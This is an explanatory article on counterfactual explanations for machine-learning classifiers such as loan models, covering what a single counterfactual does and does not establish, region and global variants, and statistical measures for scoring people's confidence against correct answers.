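# Overconfidence in machine-learning models and counterfactual explanations, and how to measure calibrated trust

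## Counterfactual explanations, confidence and calibration

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of how an input to a machine-learning model would have to differ for the model to give a different output. For example, a bank that has refused a loan might tell the applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been $40,000. Much of the appeal of such a statement is that it is short and requires no technical knowledge. But the applicant may easily and wrongly take it for a rule that covers every borrower, or for a sign that the bank's model predicts repayment well. To find out whether people are surer than they should be, a researcher has to record how sure they are and know the right answer.

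### A loan model and its boundary

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as "approve" and "reject". In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (2024), VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues built one for an experiment on explanations. Its inputs, or features, are the applicant's income, a co-applicant's income, and the loan's size and term. A learning algorithm derived its rules from a random 80% of a public set of loan applications. The result is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees whose combined output determines the class.

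Each possible application is a point in a space with one axis per feature. The classifier divides that space into an approve side and a reject side, separated by the decision boundary. In a random forest, this boundary is jagged, made of many small steps, so a $5,000 raise might move an applicant across it at one loan size but not at another.

The other 20% of the applications were not used in training. Developers hold cases back because a model can do well on the data it learned from and badly on new data. Accuracy on unseen cases is the share of them for which the model's output matches the recorded outcome, and it depends heavily on the problem. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) used the same 80/20 split on several public datasets. Its classifier had a perfect F1 score of 1.00 at telling edible mushrooms from poisonous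 ones and 0.85 at detecting heart disease. F1 is a measure related to accuracy that penalizes both false alarms and misses. In the loan experiment, the model rejected 119 of the held-back applications, and the team generated counterfactual explanations for those.

### Where the idea came from

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave counterfactual explanations their name and standard form. In their example, an applicant who earns £30,000 is refused a loan but would have received it with an income of £45,000. The general form of the explanation is that the model returned one output because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another if those variables had taken other values while everything else stayed the same. Earlier work included Martens and Provost's search for the words whose removal would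 stop a classifier from labelling a website "adult". Wachter and colleagues connected the idea to a much older discussion in philosophy about what a person would believe if the facts were different. They took from it the notion of a "closest possible world", by which the best counterfactual is the one that changes least.

They find it by search. Let x be the applicant's actual data, x′ a candidate alternative, f(x′) the model's output for that alternative and y′ the output the applicant wants. The search looks for the x′ that minimises

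λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The left-hand term is large when the output is far from its target y′, and d measures how far the alternative is from the real case. The weight λ increases each round until the output is close enough to y′.

The explanations depend heavily on the distance function d. When Wachter and colleagues tried plain squared distance on a model that predicts law students' first-year grades, one of the counterfactuals had an undergraduate grade average of 8.4, which no student can have. The grade scale is narrow, so a large jump on it added very little to the distance. They then divided each feature's change by that feature's typical spread in the data and added up the results. The new distance favoured changes to one or two features, and the explanations became readable. For example, one student would have had an average predicted grade with an admission-test score of 34.0.

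Those are point counterfactuals, since each gives one alternative input. A region (or interval) counterfactual gives a range of values for each feature, such as any income between $1,000 and $1,500 a month together with any rent between $500 and $900.

### Why it caught on

Counterfactual explanations fit the way people ask for explanations. A rejected applicant usually wants to know why the bank said no rather than yes, not everything that led to the rejection. VanNostrand and colleagues phrase this question as "Why P rather than Q". According to Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, someone who hears a counterfactual thinks from the start of both the imagined possibility and the real one, whereas a causal explanation such as "because you drank on a full stomach" brings only the facts to mind. The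 counterfactual therefore carries more information, but it also takes more mental effort.

Counterfactual explanations were also practical because they didn't require a company to explain its model's weights or reveal its trade secrets. The law-school model in the 2017 paper is tiny by current standards, but its 941 adjustable weights would still mean nothing to a student.

Wachter and colleagues argued that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains no binding right to an explanation of an individual decision. They suggested that companies could provide counterfactuals anyway, to help people understand a decision, contest it or change the next one. European law has since moved towards counterfactuals. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, summarises a ruling on a mobile operator that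 refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that a company could appropriately tell the customer how far a change in the personal data would have changed the result, and that handing over the algorithm would not be enough.

The EU AI Act's *Article 86*, with a listed start date of 2 August 2026, adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of significant decisions based on many high-risk systems. The high-risk class includes credit scoring of individuals, according to the leasing industry body Leaseurope. The EU has postponed the obligations of providers and deployers of standalone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026). In the United States, lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, and the federal consumer-finance regulator, the CFPB, applied that duty to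 complex algorithms in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025, according to NCLC's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022–03* (2022), but the statute behind it remains.

### How rarely anyone checked with people

All of this assumes that people understand counterfactual explanations. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 100 methods for producing them and found little user testing. Of 117 papers, 36 (31%) ran a user study of some kind. Only 25 tested the paper's own method on people, and 7 compared one method with another.

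Surveys of explainable AI as a whole also find few studies with human users, although their figures differ widely. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, started from 18,254 papers and confirmed a human study in 128, or 0.7%. That is probably too low, because they only looked closely at papers whose title or abstract contained phrases such as "user evaluation". Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to review 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found user studies in 11% and new methods in 77%. Their sample leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common, so the 11% figure better represents the people who build explanation methods than everyone who studies them.

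Most developers rely on computed measures instead, such as how few features an explanation changes. Liedeker and colleagues tested such measures by asking 167 people to rate counterfactual explanations from a pool of 85. The measures matched the ratings weakly, and how well they matched varied by dataset. Some human studies also reveal little about understanding, because they collect opinions that nothing in the study can show to be mistaken. Suh and colleagues complain that many of the studies they read essentially asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable, yes or no.

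### Four things to be sure about

Someone who reads the $40,000 explanation might become confident that the model is right about the world, and that people on lower incomes really do fail to repay. The explanation gives no evidence either way. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a man who finds a woman trustworthy because she is a Capricorn. "If she had been born in June, he would trust her less" correctly describes his judgment but is not evidence of whether she is trustworthy. Because people easily confuse what is true of a model with what is true of the world, the instructions to participants in *iFlip* (2026), a study of counterfactual examples for text classifiers, state that a changed prediction means a change in the model's label, not in the true one.

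A different belief is that the explanation is true of the model. Anyone with access to the model can check this by entering the same application with an income of $40,000 and seeing whether the model approves it. If it does, the explanation has local validity, meaning it holds for the case it explains. Some explanations fail this check. VanNostrand and colleagues point out that several methods for generating regions do not guarantee that every point inside the region gets the stated result. Moshkovitz and colleagues treat faithfulness to the model as a requirement in its own right, but 23.5% of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed had either not evaluated it or had taken it for granted.

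The reader may also believe that the explanation holds for other people. Read as a general rule ("applicants who earn $40,000 get the loan"), it would need global validity, and one true counterfactual is weak evidence for that. For example, in the law-school model, the test score that would have produced an average prediction was 32.4 for one student and 35.8 for another, and the second student's explanation also changed their recorded race. A rule's coverage is the share of cases it applies to, and its precision is the share of those cases in which it gives the model's actual output. If 60 of 100 applicants earn at least $40,000 and the model approves 45 of those 60, the rule's coverage is 60% and its precision is 75%.

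Finally, people can be confident that they themselves understand the model. Celar and Byrne describe a dinner guest who has used an app about fifteen times to check whether relatives are over the drink-drive limit, and who now feels able to predict its verdict for one more cousin without the phone. Subjective understanding is how well people say they understand a model, and objective understanding is their score on questions about the model that have right answers. VanNostrand and colleagues measured objective understanding with twelve such questions. They worry about the user who is "confidently wrong" and may spend months on a change that makes no difference to the outcome of their next application.

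A person can hold any combination of these beliefs. An auditor may understand a model thoroughly and, for that reason, be sure that it is bad at predicting who repays. If researchers ask only "How confident are you in the AI?", each participant has to decide which belief the question is about.

### Confidence, trust and reliance

Here, confidence means a person's stated certainty that an answer or claim is correct. Some researchers ask for a percentage, but more often they use a Likert item, a statement or question with a few ordered, labelled responses. After each prediction of the app's decision, Celar and Byrne's participants chose one of five options: not at all confident, not very confident, neither, fairly confident, or very confident. Numbering and wording vary between studies, so it helps to check both before comparing averages. For example, Liedeker and colleagues asked whether the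 model's predicted class was accurate, using a scale from 1 ("Definitely Yes") to 4 ("Definitely No"), so a lower number is more favourable.

Many classifiers give each output a confidence score between 0 and 1, which software often presents as a probability. This score may not match how often the model is right, and a user's confidence can justifiably differ from it. Someone who has studied the loan model closely might be 95% sure that it will reject an application to which it gives a rejection score of only 0.55, because the person is predicting which side of the decision boundary the application falls on, even if it is close to the boundary.

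Trust is an attitude towards the model, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of following the model's output, and overreliance is following it when it is wrong. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) consider questionnaires open to bias and misreading. They had participants choose between the model's estimate of a house price and their own, and called the choice "demonstrated trust". This behaviour is easier to observe than an attitude, but it is not quite the same thing as trust. A person who knows nothing about house prices may follow a model without thinking highly of it, because the alternative is a guess.

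### Calibration and discrimination

A person's confidence is calibrated when it matches the proportion of their answers that are correct. For example, about 80% of the predictions they make with 80% confidence turn out right. A person is overconfident when their average confidence is higher than the proportion they get right. Discrimination is the separate skill of being more confident when right than when wrong, whatever the average confidence. Suppose someone predicts the loan model's output for three applicants.

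| Prediction | Stated confidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant A: approve | 95% | correct |
| Applicant B: reject | 85% | incorrect |
| Applicant C: approve | 75% | incorrect |

The average confidence is 85% and only one answer in three is correct, so this person is badly overconfident. Their discrimination is still perfect, because the correct answer has the highest rating. Three answers are too few to judge anyone by, but the same pattern can occur across three hundred. Conversely, someone who tosses a coin for every applicant and always reports 50% confidence will be well calibrated, but their ratings won't help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

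Published work does not always distinguish calibration from discrimination. Under the heading of "calibrated understanding", VanNostrand and colleagues hypothesize that people with more confidence also score higher on the questions about the model. That could be true even if every participant overestimated their score by thirty percentage points, so a positive result would be evidence that confidence discriminates between people with higher and lower scores, but would not show whether they were overconfident. With Likert items, a researcher can check whether "very confident" answers are right more often than "fairly confident" ones, but cannot calculate overconfidence by subtracting the proportion correct from stated confidence, because "fairly confident" does not stand for any particular percentage.

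## What a counterfactual explanation does and does not establish about a model

Whether an applicant is too sure of the $40,000 explanation depends on what follows from it. This is more a question of logic and geometry than of psychology, and we can work out most of the answer using a model with two features.

### The nearest input with the desired output

A counterfactual for an input x is the nearest input x′ for which the model's output f(x′) is the desired one. Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, write the search for it as a constrained optimisation problem:

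minimise d(x, x′) subject to h(x′) ≥ τ

Here d is again the distance, h(x′) is the model's score for x′, and τ is the minimum score for approval, often 0.5. Wachter and colleagues' formula replaces the constraint with a penalty for missing the target. The constrained version makes it easier to see that a counterfactual involves two claims: x′ gets the desired output, and nothing closer does.

Much of the information in a counterfactual explanation comes from the claim that no closer point has a different output. *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls a counterfactual "strong" if it is the nearest point with a different output. If x′ is a strong counterfactual for an input x, every point closer to x than x′ gets the same output as x. A "weak" counterfactual is any point with a different output, and it reveals nothing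 about other points. Practical algorithms usually produce weak counterfactuals, because they search locally for a point that changes the output and don't prove that no closer one exists.

Counterfactual tools can suggest much larger changes than are needed to alter a prediction. *Counterfactual Maps* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2026) computed the true nearest counterfactuals for random forests of 100 trees on five datasets and compared them with what common tools returned. On one dataset, the counterfactuals from DiCE, a popular tool that samples alternatives, were on average 4.8 times as far away as necessary, though on another they were about as close as possible. DiCE also found no valid counterfactual for between 1% and 17% of the queries, depending on the dataset. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) tested Wachter and colleagues' method on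 3,755 predictions. The method produced a point that passed a check against the model in 92% of cases for tree ensembles and 89% for neural networks. Those points changed about 20 features on average, when changing about two would have been enough. An applicant who received such an explanation could easily overestimate how much has to change.

### Two applicants

Suppose a model approves a loan if the applicant earns at least $40,000 and owes at most $10,000, or earns at least $60,000 regardless of debt. Applicant A earns $35,000 and owes $8,000. The bank correctly tells A that an income of $40,000 would have been enough. No smaller raise would have changed the decision.

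Applicant B also has an income of 35 but owes 20. The model would still refuse B at an income of 40 because B's debt is too high. B needs either an income of 60, or an income of 40 and a debt of 10. The first option changes one feature by 25 and the second changes two features by 15 in total, so which is "nearest" depends on the distance function.

A's explanation is locally valid because f(x′) is the desired output for A. A general rule consists of a condition that selects cases, such as "refused applicants with incomes below 40", and a change to those cases, such as "raise income to 40". The rule is globally valid only if the change works in every case it covers. B is a counterexample, so this rule is not globally valid, even though the explanation it came from is true.

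If the bank has refused ten applicants with incomes below 40, and four of them have debts of at most 10, the rule works for those four, so its precision is 40%. Someone who had read only A's explanation and felt 90% sure about each of the ten would be badly overconfident. A's explanation is true, but it doesn't mention debt because A's debt did not need to change.

### Coverage and precision

The terms come from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*. An anchor is a rule that is nearly sufficient for the model's output on a given case. For example, if a film review contains the words "not" and "bad", their model almost always classifies it as positive, whatever the other words are. Let A be the rule, x the case it explains, and D a distribution of similar cases z. Then

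precision(A) = the probability that f(z) = f(x), for z drawn from D among the cases that satisfy A

coverage(A) = the probability that a case z drawn from D satisfies A

An anchor is a rule whose precision reaches a chosen threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 95%. Among these rules, they prefer the one with the highest coverage. Their algorithm estimates precision by sampling, so the rule meets the threshold with high probability rather than certainty.

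An anchor describes when the output stays the same, whereas a counterfactual describes a change. The definitions also apply to counterfactuals if precision is the share of covered cases that get the desired output after the change. A globally valid rule then has a precision of 100%. Suppose the bank refused 20 applicants in all, the ten above and ten more who earn between 40 and 59 and owe more than 10.

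| Rule | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| If your income is below 40, raise it to 40 | 50% | 40% |
| If your income is below 40 and your debt is at most 10, raise your income to 40 | 20% | 100% |
| Raise your income to 60 | 100% | 100% |

A's explanation supports the second rule, which includes the missing condition. The third rule is true for everyone, but it specifies a raise of 25 for A when 5 would be enough.

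Both figures depend on D. When Ribeiro and colleagues explained an image classifier, they kept the part of the picture that formed the anchor and covered the rest with other images, which produced beagles underwater and in the sky. A precision measured on such pictures may not apply to ordinary photographs. Likewise, the first rule in the table would have higher precision at a bank whose refused applicants had smaller debts.

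Ribeiro and colleagues say an explanation has "unclear coverage" when it doesn't show which other cases it applies to. They define human precision as the fraction of a person's confident predictions about the model that are correct. They were concerned that unclear coverage leads to low human precision. In their user study, people predicted the model more precisely with anchors than with explanations that weight each feature.

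### What a single counterfactual leaves open

People may also take a counterfactual as a sign of which feature matters most. Suppose applicant C earns 45 and owes 15, and the model would approve C with an income of 60 or with a debt of 10. Each option changes one feature, but if the bank mentions only the income, C might well conclude that debt is unimportant. Ignatiev and colleagues studied how often such ties occur in tree ensembles by listing all the counterfactuals that change the fewest features. The median number per prediction was 19 and the maximum was 17,697. These figures leave out 428 of the 3,755 predictions, for which the program had not finished after five minutes. An explainer that returns one counterfactual may therefore be returning one of dozens that are equally close.

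Values close to x′ may not work either. The example model is monotone (a higher income never hurts), so A would also get the loan with an income of 45. But A can't work this out from the explanation, which doesn't show that the model is monotone. A random forest could approve an income of 40 and refuse one of 43. An income just below x′ would almost certainly fail, because the nearest counterfactual lies at the decision boundary. With an income of 39.9, A would be refused again. Maragno and colleagues give this sensitivity to small deviations as their main reason for replacing points with regions.

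Günther and colleagues generalise the problem by starting with all the models that someone considers possible and keeping only those that agree with the known output for x. They then remove any model for which the explanation would be false. The explanation is informative if this second step makes the set less complex, as measured by Rademacher complexity, which is how well the models in a set can fit random labels. They prove that counterfactual explanations are uninformative if all one knows is that the model is a differentiable function. For a weak counterfactual, the intuition is that a sufficiently flexible model can give the desired output at x′ and still do almost anything elsewhere, so learning about x′ hardly narrows down the possibilities.

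Counterfactuals become informative when the model's score can change only so fast. Suppose the bank discloses that the score never moves by more than 0.01 per $1,000 of income, and that it was 0.03 above the threshold at x′. Then, with everything else unchanged, any income within $3,000 of the income in x′ would also lead to approval. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose such properties. Without this disclosure, they consider current explanations of individual decisions meaningless for auditing and regulation. This is a strong conclusion, and it depends on a strict definition, because even a weak counterfactual gives the applicant one application that the model would approve.

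A counterfactual can reveal a great deal about a linear model. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) works out which other points' outputs follow from a set of counterfactuals, and how many counterfactuals are needed to recover the whole boundary. With straight-line distance and no limits on the features, one true nearest counterfactual x′ is enough, because the boundary passes through x′ at a right angle to the line from the original input x. How confident a person should be after seeing a counterfactual therefore depends partly on what they already know about the type of model.

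The advice may also stop working when a bank retrains its model. Maragno and colleagues show that even a safety margin around x′ does not prevent this. Their model approves any point whose second feature is at least 1 and ignores the first feature. The coordinates they print don't quite produce the failure, but a point further along the first axis does. Suppose the explanation tells someone at (30, 0) to move to (30, 1.2), which leaves a margin of 0.2. Retraining then gives the first feature a tiny weight, so that approval requires the second feature minus 0.01 times the first to be at least 1. The recommended point comes to only 0.9, so the model rejects it.

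*Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles* (2022) offers a probabilistic guarantee that a counterfactual will remain valid when the model changes, but the guarantee depends on assumptions about how the new model will differ from the old one. The paper also cites evidence that counterfactuals in regions with plenty of data remain valid after model changes more often than those closest to the original input, so the smallest change is not always the safest to recommend.

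A change that flips the model's output may not change the real outcome. *CONFEX* (2025) tries to reduce this mismatch with conformal prediction, which uses held-back cases to build a set of labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. But this rate holds on average for cases like the held-back ones, and a counterfactual is not a typical case. In one of the paper's illustrations, the search for a counterfactual ended in an area with no data. *CONFEX* therefore aims for the harder guarantee that the rate holds at each point.

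Even that would concern only people who already have the features in x′. If A takes a second job to reach an income of 40, A may or may not repay as reliably as people who earned 40 all along. To find out, the bank would need evidence about how raising someone's income affects repayment, which neither the model nor its explanations provide.

### From points to regions

A region counterfactual can settle the question about nearby values. Maragno and colleagues require the desired output at x′ and also at every point within a margin ρ of it:

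minimise d(x, x′) subject to h(x′ + s) ≥ τ for every s with ‖s‖ ≤ ρ

If the norm ‖s‖ is the largest change in any single feature, the region is a box with one interval per feature. For A and a margin of 2, the box is centred on an income of 42 and a debt of 8, so any income from 40 to 44 works with any debt from 6 to 10.

The constraint covers infinitely many points, so the algorithm can't check them one at a time. It starts with the nearest ordinary counterfactual and searches the box around it for a point that the model would reject. If it finds one, it adds that point's offset from the centre to a list, finds the nearest centre for which the model would accept the points at all the listed offsets, and searches again. It stops when it finds no more rejected points. Maragno and colleagues prove that this works for decision trees, tree ensembles and neural networks, although only numerical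 features can vary.

The guarantee makes the advice more demanding. With a margin of 3, A's box would have to be centred on an income of 43 and a debt of 7, so A would also have to pay off some debt. Readers can also easily mistake the edges of a region for the limits of what the model approves. Every point inside A's box, where income runs from 40 to 44, leads to approval, but an income of 45 does too.

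Ignatiev and colleagues extend the guarantee differently, by listing both the features to change and the features that must keep their current values. The desired output then holds whatever values the other features take. If the example model also had the loan's term as an input but ignored it, A's explanation would be "raise your income to 40 and keep your debt at 8, and the term doesn't matter". In their experiments, explanations changed a median of one feature, but guaranteeing the result also required holding a median of 7 other features fixed in tree ensembles and 17 in neural networks. A point counterfactual with one change looks simpler because it leaves these conditions out.

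VanNostrand and colleagues name LORE and LEWIS as region methods that do not guarantee the outcome throughout the region. A third method, RFOCSE, has an exact version that takes too long on ensembles of reasonable size and a faster version that gives up the guarantee. According to Ignatiev and colleagues, some methods derive the region from a simpler model fitted around the case, while others rely on testing altered inputs. With either approach, the real classifier may give a different outcome somewhere inside the region. *FACET* does guarantee the outcome throughout the region for tree ensembles. It produced the explanations in VanNostrand and colleagues' experiment, where participants who saw regions understood the model better and were more confident than those who saw points. The extra confidence might not be justified for a region without a guarantee.

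### Five types of counterfactual

The difference between A's explanation and a general rule is part of a larger classification. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (Amgoud and Cooper, 2026) defines nine axioms (properties that a method for producing counterfactuals might have) and works out which combinations are possible. Its example classifier decides where to take a friend based on the temperature and the friend's favourite activity.

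| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | beach | beach | beach |
| Mild | mountain | cinema | cinema |
| Freezing | cinema | cinema | mountain |

A necessary reason is a part of the actual case without which the decision would have been different. "Hot" is a global necessary reason for the beach, since the classifier chooses the beach only when it is hot. A local necessary reason applies to a single case. For a climber on a mild day, "mild" is a local necessary reason for the mountain, because any other temperature would change the decision. It is not a global one, since the classifier also chooses the mountain for skiers when it is freezing.

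A sufficient reason is a set of values whose presence would have changed the decision. "Reading" is a global sufficient reason against the mountain because no reader goes there. Amgoud and Cooper divide local sufficient reasons into two types, both of which may contain only values that the actual case lacks. A "sceptical" reason rules out the original decision in every case where it appears, as "reading" does for the climber on a mild day. A "credulous" reason only has to change the decision in the case at hand. For example, a friend who likes reading goes to the cinema on a freezing day, but would have gone to the mountain if they had preferred skiing. "Skiing" is therefore a credulous reason but not a sceptical one, because a skier still goes to the cinema on a mild day.

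"An income of 40" is a credulous sufficient reason for A, because B could have the same income and still be refused. "An income of 60" is a sceptical one. A has no necessary reasons that involve income alone, because the model would also refuse A at 36. Amgoud and Cooper argue that necessary reasons suit people better because these reasons are shorter and fewer. They base this on the definitions and earlier psychology rather than on a user test. Necessary reasons will often not exist for features with many possible values.

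Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing methods, including all those that look for the nearest alternative input, produce credulous sufficient reasons. One of their impossibility theorems helps explain why. No method can always return an explanation, use only values that are new to the case, and also guarantee that the explanation holds wherever those values appear. Developers generally want the first two properties, because applicants expect an answer and want to know what to change. The third property, which Amgoud and Cooper call Strong Validity, would make the explanation safe to apply to other people. A credulous reason has to satisfy only their Weak Validity, which corresponds to local validity.

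Local explanations are also much easier to check. For a model written as a logical formula over n yes/no features, the time to check a credulous reason grows in proportion to n. Checking a global or sceptical sufficient reason requires ruling out every possible exception. This is co-NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Checking that a counterfactual is the nearest one is just as hard. An applicant with access to the model could confirm in seconds that an income of 40 is enough for them, but might never be able to confirm that it is enough for everybody.

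### Explanations for groups and whole populations

Some methods aim at general explanations from the start. *Unifying Perspectives* (Furman, Wielopolski et al., 2024) describes counterfactuals by the shift d that a method adds to a case x, giving x′ = x + d. A local counterfactual has its own shift for each case, a global one has the same shift for every case, and a group-wise one has a shift for each of several groups.

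A single shift is easy to communicate, but it must be large enough for the case furthest from the boundary, so other cases may change more than they need to. If the shift can only change income, A and B both have to gain 25, although A needs only 5. A smaller shift that adds 5 to income and takes 10 off debt works for B but would leave A with a debt of −2. The GLOBE-CE method keeps the direction the same for everyone but varies the distance, so that A gains 5 and B gains 25. Group-wise methods can also vary the direction. For example, low-debt applicants might raise their income a little, while high-debt applicants also reduce their debt.

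Furman and colleagues' own method chooses the groups and their shifts at the same time. It can also require each x′ to lie where the data contain enough similar cases with the desired output, which helps avoid results like the negative debt. But it needs a differentiable model, so it can't be used with random forests.

When researchers compare global methods, they report the general rule's precision, which is the share of cases for which the explanation works. Precision varies widely. On a dataset of handwritten digits, it was 0% for GLOBE-CE, 30% for GLANCE and 100% for Furman and colleagues' method. On a simple artificial dataset, all three reached at least 99%, but Furman and colleagues' method needed changes almost twice as large as GLOBE-CE's (0.48 against 0.25). A reader who sees only the resulting advice can't tell what share of cases it works for.

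Khouna and colleagues avoid the compromise by using a "counterfactual map" instead of a short rule. A tree ensemble divides the space of inputs into boxes, each with a single output, and the map links every possible input to the nearest box with the desired output. Each applicant gets a true nearest counterfactual, usually within milliseconds, but the map is far too big for any of them to read. Building it took from 0.2 seconds to about nine minutes on their five datasets, and they expect this step to limit its use on much larger problems.

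## Scoring confidence ratings against correct answers

A researcher can test how well someone understands the loan model by showing them new applications and asking whether the model will approve or reject each one, and how sure they are. The conclusion about their confidence depends on the statistic used and, with many rating scales, on an assumption about what the ratings mean.

Suppose a participant makes 100 predictions, gets 58 right, and rates their confidence in each from 1 to 5. We assume for now that the ratings stand for evenly spaced percentages from 50% to 100%. The scale starts at 50% because a person who thinks their answer is probably wrong should switch to the other one.

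| Rating | Assumed confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 15 | 8 | 53% |
| 3 | 75% | 25 | 14 | 56% |
| 4 | 87.5% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 5 | 100% | 20 | 13 | 65% |

### Bias and the calibration curve

The simplest measure is bias, the mean confidence c̄ minus the proportion correct ā:

bias = c̄ − ā

Here it is 79.4% − 58%, so the participant is overconfident by about 21 percentage points. A negative bias would mean underconfidence.

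Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in this average. To reveal them, a researcher groups the answers by stated confidence and plots the share correct in each group, which gives a calibration curve. A perfectly calibrated person's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it show overconfidence. In the example, only the lowest-confidence group is on the diagonal, and answers rated as certain were right 65% of the time.

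Expected calibration error, which machine-learning researchers use mainly for model confidence scores, reduces the curve to one number. If group j contains nⱼ of the n answers, with confidence cⱼ and proportion correct aⱼ, then

expected calibration error = Σ (nⱼ/n) |cⱼ − aⱼ|

This is the average gap between the curve and the diagonal, with larger groups counting for more. In the example it equals the bias, because no group is underconfident. It tends to be too high in small samples, because chance produces gaps and the formula ignores their direction. A perfectly calibrated person who gives ten answers at 70% confidence will show an average gap of about 11 points in that group.

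### The Brier score

The Brier score measures the error of each confidence rating separately. Let cᵢ be the confidence in answer i, and let oᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower is better. Someone who always reports 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Baranski and Petrusic (1994), in *The calibration and resolution of confidence in perceptual judgments*, set out a standard way of splitting the score into parts:

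Brier score = ā(1 − ā) + Σ (nⱼ/n)(cⱼ − aⱼ)² − Σ (nⱼ/n)(aⱼ − ā)²

The term ā(1 − ā) depends only on the share of answers that are right. The next term is the calibration error, with squared gaps instead of absolute ones. The last term, resolution, lowers the score and is large when some confidence groups are much more accurate than others. For the example, the sum is 0.244 + 0.057 − 0.002 = 0.299. This participant would have scored better by answering "50%" every time.

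Calibration and resolution can change independently. When Baranski and Petrusic told people after every trial of a difficult visual task whether they had been right, resolution improved but calibration did not. The total Brier score can hide such differences. It can also improve for reasons unrelated to confidence, because its ā(1 − ā) term falls from 0.244 at 58% correct to 0.09 at 90% correct. An explanation that makes the model easier to predict will therefore tend to lower the Brier score even if people judge their own answers no better.

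### Measuring discrimination

Psychologists often call discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity", where metacognition is a person's assessment of their own thinking. In their terms, the type-1 task here is to tell approvals from rejections, and the type-2 task is to tell one's own right answers from one's wrong ones.

One type-2 measure treats every rating at or above a chosen cut-off as "confident". *How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* (2019) defines a type-2 hit as a confident correct answer and a type-2 false alarm as a confident incorrect one. With a cut-off of 4, the participant was confident in 31 of the 58 correct answers (a hit rate of 53%) and 19 of the 42 incorrect ones (a false-alarm rate of 45%). Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every cut-off gives the type-2 receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

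The area under this curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. There are 58 × 42 = 2,436 such pairs. The correct answer has the higher rating in 1,077 of them and the lower rating in 817, and the other 542 are ties:

AUC = (1,077 + ½ × 542) / 2,436 = 0.55

An AUC of 0.5 means no discrimination and 1 means perfect discrimination. With only 100 answers, the 95% confidence interval here runs from about 0.44 to 0.67, which includes 0.5, so the participant's ratings may show no discrimination.

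Gamma, an older measure, uses the same pairs but ignores ties. If C is the number of pairs in which the correct answer has the higher rating, and D the number in which it has the lower one, then

gamma = (C − D) / (C + D) = 260 / 1,894 = 0.14

It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no discrimination.

Both measures rise when the task gets easier, which is a drawback when comparing explanations. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on six large datasets. On average, the AUC rose by 2.29 standard deviations from the hardest questions to the easiest, and gamma rose by 2.95. If one type of explanation makes the loan model easier to predict, the group that sees it will probably have a higher AUC, even if its members are no better at spotting their mistakes.

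Meta-d′ was designed to help with this problem. It builds on d′, the standard measure of type-1 performance:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of the model's approvals that the participant predicts correctly, F is the share of its rejections that they mistake for approvals, and z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the normal curve. Someone with H = 84% and F = 16% has a d′ of about 2. *Knowing that you know that you know* (2024) defines meta-d′ as the d′ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the participant's pattern of confidence ratings. Dividing one by the other gives the M-ratio:

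M-ratio = meta-d′ / d′

If the person with a d′ of 2 has a meta-d′ of 1, their M-ratio is 0.5, which means their ratings are only as informative as those of an ideal observer who finds the task much harder. In Rahnev's tests, the M-ratio fell by only 0.18 standard deviations as the questions became easier, so difficulty affects it much less than it affects the AUC.

Measuring discrimination also takes a lot of data. Rahnev correlated the scores from each person's odd-numbered and even-numbered trials. The correlation averaged 0.42 for samples of 50 trials and 0.86 for samples of 100, and he recommends at least 100 trials per person for studying individual differences. VanNostrand and colleagues' twelve questions are far too few. Researchers can pool the answers of many participants, but a pooled AUC partly reflects differences between people. If the participants who understand the model best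 also use the top of the scale most, the pooled AUC will be high even if no participant can tell which of their own answers are wrong.

### Correlation is not calibration

Suppose four participants score 55%, 60%, 65% and 70%, and their average confidence is 85%, 90%, 95% and 100%. The correlation between confidence and score is a perfect 1, yet everyone is overconfident by 30 points. In general, for any constant k and any positive m,

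corr(k + m·c, a) = corr(c, a)

so adding 30 points to everybody's confidence, or halving it, leaves the correlation unchanged. The bias does change.

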